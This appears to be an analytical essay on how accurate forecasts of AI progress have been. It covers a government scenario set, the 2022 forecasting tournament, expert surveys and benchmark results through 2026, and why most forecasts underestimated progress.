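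The first set had a single scale for AI use, so the Office couldn't distinguish a country where nearly everyone works alongside AI from one where AI has replaced many workers. In response to reviewers' comments, it made the change to jobs to separate the two cases.

In 2023 the Office left out favourable futures because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve and because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need government action. No scenario scored above 3 for cooperation. The set therefore excluded a future with capable, well-controlled AI and shared international standards, though not because the Office thought it impossible. Augmented Growth now covers that future, but a department that used only the first edition could not have tested a policy against it.

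The timing and causes look weaker than the range of scores. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, progress is gradual through the mid-2020s. Late in the decade, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents and surprise the large companies. By 2026, the large companies were already selling increasingly autonomous agents built on general-purpose models. The open-source breakthrough could still happen, but a department that had watched only independent developers for signs of autonomous AI would have missed the large companies' agents.

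Nothing else in the Office's account of events since 2023 falls clearly outside the first set's range. China's rise as the leader in openly available models was a major change, for instance, but two of the scenarios already had very open access and poor international cooperation. The set's scores ran from 1 to 5 on three of the five scales, so few events could have fallen outside its range.

### Whether a wide set can be wrong

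If a set of scenarios ranges from a stall to a takeoff, nearly any outcome will fall inside it, and the Office also allows for mixtures of its scenarios. The Office might fairly reply that scenarios are tools for testing policies, not predictions, and that people should judge them by whether they improve plans. But a department that tests a plan against five futures still relies on the Office's judgement that these are the futures worth testing.

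A wide set of scenarios can be wrong about anything they all share. The 2026 edition, for example, would be wrong if AI in 2030 were about as capable as it is now. The OECD's set was easier to prove wrong because Hobbs and colleagues gave numbers. By February 2026, the software time horizon had already passed the upper limit in their stalling scenario.

Evaluators can also make a team pay for a wide range. The interval score does this when the team says how likely it is that the truth lies inside:

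interval score = width of range + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the truth outside the range

Here α is the probability the team gives to the true value falling outside its range, and a lower score is better. Suppose two teams each give an 80% range for how many times the time horizon will double by 2030, so α is 0.2. One says 3 to 9 doublings and the other says 0 to 14. If the answer is 8, they score 6 and 14, so the first team does better. If the answer is 10, the first team scores 6 + 10 × 1 = 16 and the second still scores 14. The second team can no longer get full marks just by giving a very wide range.

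The 2026 British set also needs predictions for earlier dates. Progress in its slow scenarios slows only after 2028, and AI reaches the levels in Transformation Economy and Take-Off only from 2029, so someone who checks in 2027 will find little to tell the trajectories apart. The Office could state what each trajectory implies for the end of 2027 and of 2028, such as a range of time horizons and a share of firms that let agents work without supervision. For each trajectory, it could also name a result that would rule it out. It could keep the meaning of every score fixed and ask people who didn't write the scenarios to grade the old edition before it publishes the next.

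## How accurate AI forecasts have been

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned of how well AI systems would do on four tests. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to rise from about 7% to 13% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50%. On the MMLU exam questions, they expected 57% and the best system scored about 68%. Progress at recognising actions in videos was close to the forecast, while progress at coping with deliberately altered images was slower than forecast.

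The MATH result, which people often cite as proof that forecasters underestimate AI, also shows how much a deadline can matter. Google announced the 50% score in the last days of June 2022. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, so if the question had closed a week earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. It asked 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

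| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But one advance in reasoning could raise all four results together, and if we treat the four outcomes as a single question, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

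The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expected more progress in general. On climate technology, that expectation made them less accurate than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

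Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report, likewise finds "overall performance parity." Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

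The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, so the overall result is weak evidence about whether people can forecast AI better than a formula can.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median forecast for when AI could write a high-school essay was 2026. Chatbots could write passable ones by about 2023. Other milestones arrived later than forecast, and Asterisk counted as many forecasts in that survey that were too early as were too late.

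In the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that researchers gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. These included AI that could build a payment-processing website on its own and AI that could fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. AI has probably reached the fine-tuning milestone. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, and Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025 the best system had scored 1.13 on five of the seven problems, where 1 is the level of human experts. This is good evidence but not proof, because the score leaves out two problems and each problem comes with working code to start from.

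Reaching a milestone a few years before its median date isn't a serious error, and the late ones can't show up yet.

The surveys' dates for HLMI suggest a larger problem. Portfolio reports that the 50% date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop. A forecaster who has used the evidence well should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts missed something. That inference is weaker here because each round surveyed different people and nearly all of the change came after ChatGPT's release.

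### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, which makes them much more bullish than AI Impacts' respondents. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

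| | At the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

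The respondents forecast the benchmarks well. Two of the five medians were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though they expected powerful AI sooner than almost anyone else.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. For the last category, many respondents had correctly argued that AI would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but OpenAI's definition also counted giving substantial help to a novice.

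### LEAP's forecasts against events

Few of the LEAP panel's forecasts have formally resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of them, and his own forecasts as a panel member, with events up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, and that experts had been closer but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. His figures are mostly accurate, though some of the misses are less clear-cut than they seem.

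On FrontierMath, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026. His own forecast was higher than most, at 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and was still years too slow. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise a system's score without any change in the system, so some of the rise may come from the update. The update seems very unlikely to explain most of the jump from 40% to 94% in nine months, but the two scores aren't directly comparable.

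In late 2025, the LEAP survey asked experts what AI systems would score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

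That set has only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). With so few problems, the score could differ a lot from the system's true ability by chance, and a 95% interval for that ability runs from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI could already do. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name a problem set alongside it. That score may come from a different quarter's problems, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 33%. Both scores are well above the 14% that experts expected for a year later.

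Todd writes that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that AI had reached this by April. But the Forecasting Research Institute puts Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, at 3 hours 6 minutes. By that figure, AI had exceeded only the public's median forecast of 3 hours, though it was close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5 with more than seven months of the year left. If the horizon was nearer 4 hours, as other readings of METR's chart suggest, AI had already exceeded all three. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

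Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which has overall predicted faster progress than has occurred, forecast revenue of only $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

Use of AI at work also grew somewhat faster than forecast. Most panelists expected workers to be using AI on 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

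Todd published his comparison in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. His own median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. A review in January 2027 could therefore find more forecasts that were too fast. The errors were smaller on the questions about 2025, which don't have this problem.

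### An unverified proof

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Nobody has independently verified the result, and Todd says formal validation could take several years.

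If the proof holds, almost every forecast was much too slow. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of doing so by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics.

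Forecasts about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems can resolve differently because their criteria differ. LEAP asked whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a problem, so a proof that people and AI produced together could count. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. A sound proof could therefore resolve LEAP's question well before Metaculus's. A flawed proof would resolve neither, so an evaluator should treat both questions as open and leave them out of any average until mathematicians have checked the proof.

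### Forecasts that were too fast

Several well-known people made the opposite mistake. The AI Forecast Ledger lists three missed predictions about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that it would be smarter than any human (Elon Musk), and that AI agents would join the workforce (Sam Altman of OpenAI). Two of these are hard to grade, because Amodei's depends on whose code counts and Altman had said only that agents *may* join the workforce.

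Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. In terms of the pace ratio, events moved at 33% to 100% of the pace the leaders described. A six-month prediction that takes 18 months is only a year late, which an employer could easily handle. But at the same ratio, a five-year prediction could be ten years late. Todd's rule is based on short-range predictions, and there is no good reason yet to apply it to a leader's date for AGI.

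People close to the subject also overestimated progress on some benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among its staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the AI Digest survey, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. All three ranked high, but they did worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench. They gained on other forecasters by expecting faster progress in cybersecurity and slower growth in public concern.

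Forecasts about the wider economy have done well so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. They deserve some credit, since bolder claims about agents and jobs were getting a lot of attention. But their accuracy is weak evidence of who understands AI best, because people who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it in 2060 mostly made the same forecast.

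### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Several mistakes could produce a forecast of too little progress, and each points to a different assumption.

Many forecasters expected AI to return to an older, slower trend. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two rates. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the older rate was about 8 points a year and the newer one about 15, so if the faster rate continued, a forecast halfway between them would be about 5 points too low after 18 months. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is one doubling of the 80% time horizon. LEAP's experts seem to have expected a rate even closer to the older one, since their time-horizon forecast for 2026 implies roughly the old seven-month doubling.

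The faulty assumption here is about the trend. A forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will continue has good reason to put her median between them, though it will then be somewhat wrong either way. A wide range, or a separate forecast for each trend, would have been more informative than the midpoint. This explanation doesn't apply to the tournament, because the faster trend hadn't started in 2022.

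Some forecasters read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. One way to see this is to use odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a score goes from 10% to 20% in a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. If they keep growing at that rate, the scores compare with a straight line as follows:

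| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 points a year | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Multiply the odds by 2.25 a year | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% |

Assuming that equal gains in score represent equal gains in ability leads to forecasts that are too low in the early and middle part of a test's life. The curve of scores flattens near the top, where forecasts can instead be too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which started 2025 at 72%, some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was 7 points too high.

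Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, to $30.4 billion. In proportional terms, the old data and the low growth estimate each account for roughly half of the error.

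This bears on the background condition that funding continues. Forecasters may have accepted that condition and still expected much less funding than arrived. The amount can matter a great deal, as the revised dates from Tom Davidson's takeoff model show. But revenue is an imperfect guide to investment, and it may have grown because AI got better, which would make it a result of fast progress rather than an explanation for it. The tournament included a direct question about American spending on computing research, but that question doesn't resolve until 2030.

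Finally, a test may be easier than the ability it stands for, in which case it is wrong to assume that test results carry over to that ability. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 might have reasoned that winning would take broad, flexible intelligence, which she thought was far away. If a narrower skill was enough, she was wrong about the test but could still be right that broad intelligence was far away. Similarly, some respondents forecasting Cybench in 2025 argued from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores.

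The small economic effects fit this explanation, and so do Naam's figures for AI on real tasks inside companies. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a trial in which at least one AI gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of ten problems, but the systems also produced a lot of nonsense that experts had to sort through. Revenue is evidence against this explanation, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. A valid Navier–Stokes proof would be stronger evidence against it. Todd's forecast was only 7% partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

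The mistake about the trend is the best-supported explanation for the errors in forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, because the experts' time-horizon forecast closely matches the old doubling time. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for the trend and the scale at the end of 2025. If these were the main mistakes, panels that make the same corrections should stop erring in one direction. But if the tests are too easy, forecasters can correct their score predictions and still not know when AI will do an engineer's job.

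### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The forecasters in the tournament who were most accurate about 2025 did not agree about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk, including the risk from AI.

A correlation near zero rules out a strong link but not a modest one. If the calculation included all 169 participants, the margin of error would be about 0.15 either way. The true link could be larger still, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations towards zero. Few of those questions were about AI, so someone could have scored well by being right about carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

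The AI Digest survey is more directly relevant and found much the same. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey covered only one year and a few closely related benchmarks.

Such a link might be weak even with plenty of data, because two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good sign of progress towards AGI, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly without settling it.

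Groups can also change their long-range views faster than they build a track record. In 2022, superforecasters expected less from AI than experts did. By spring 2026, they had moved further than the experts towards expecting a large impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, so readers who discount superforecasters' timelines because of their errors in the tournament would no longer be discounting the later dates.

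One of the tournament's remaining questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be better by 2.2, a large margin for one question, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by less than 0.1. Both groups expect a "no", but that result would do very little to show that the superforecasters had been right to doubt the experts.
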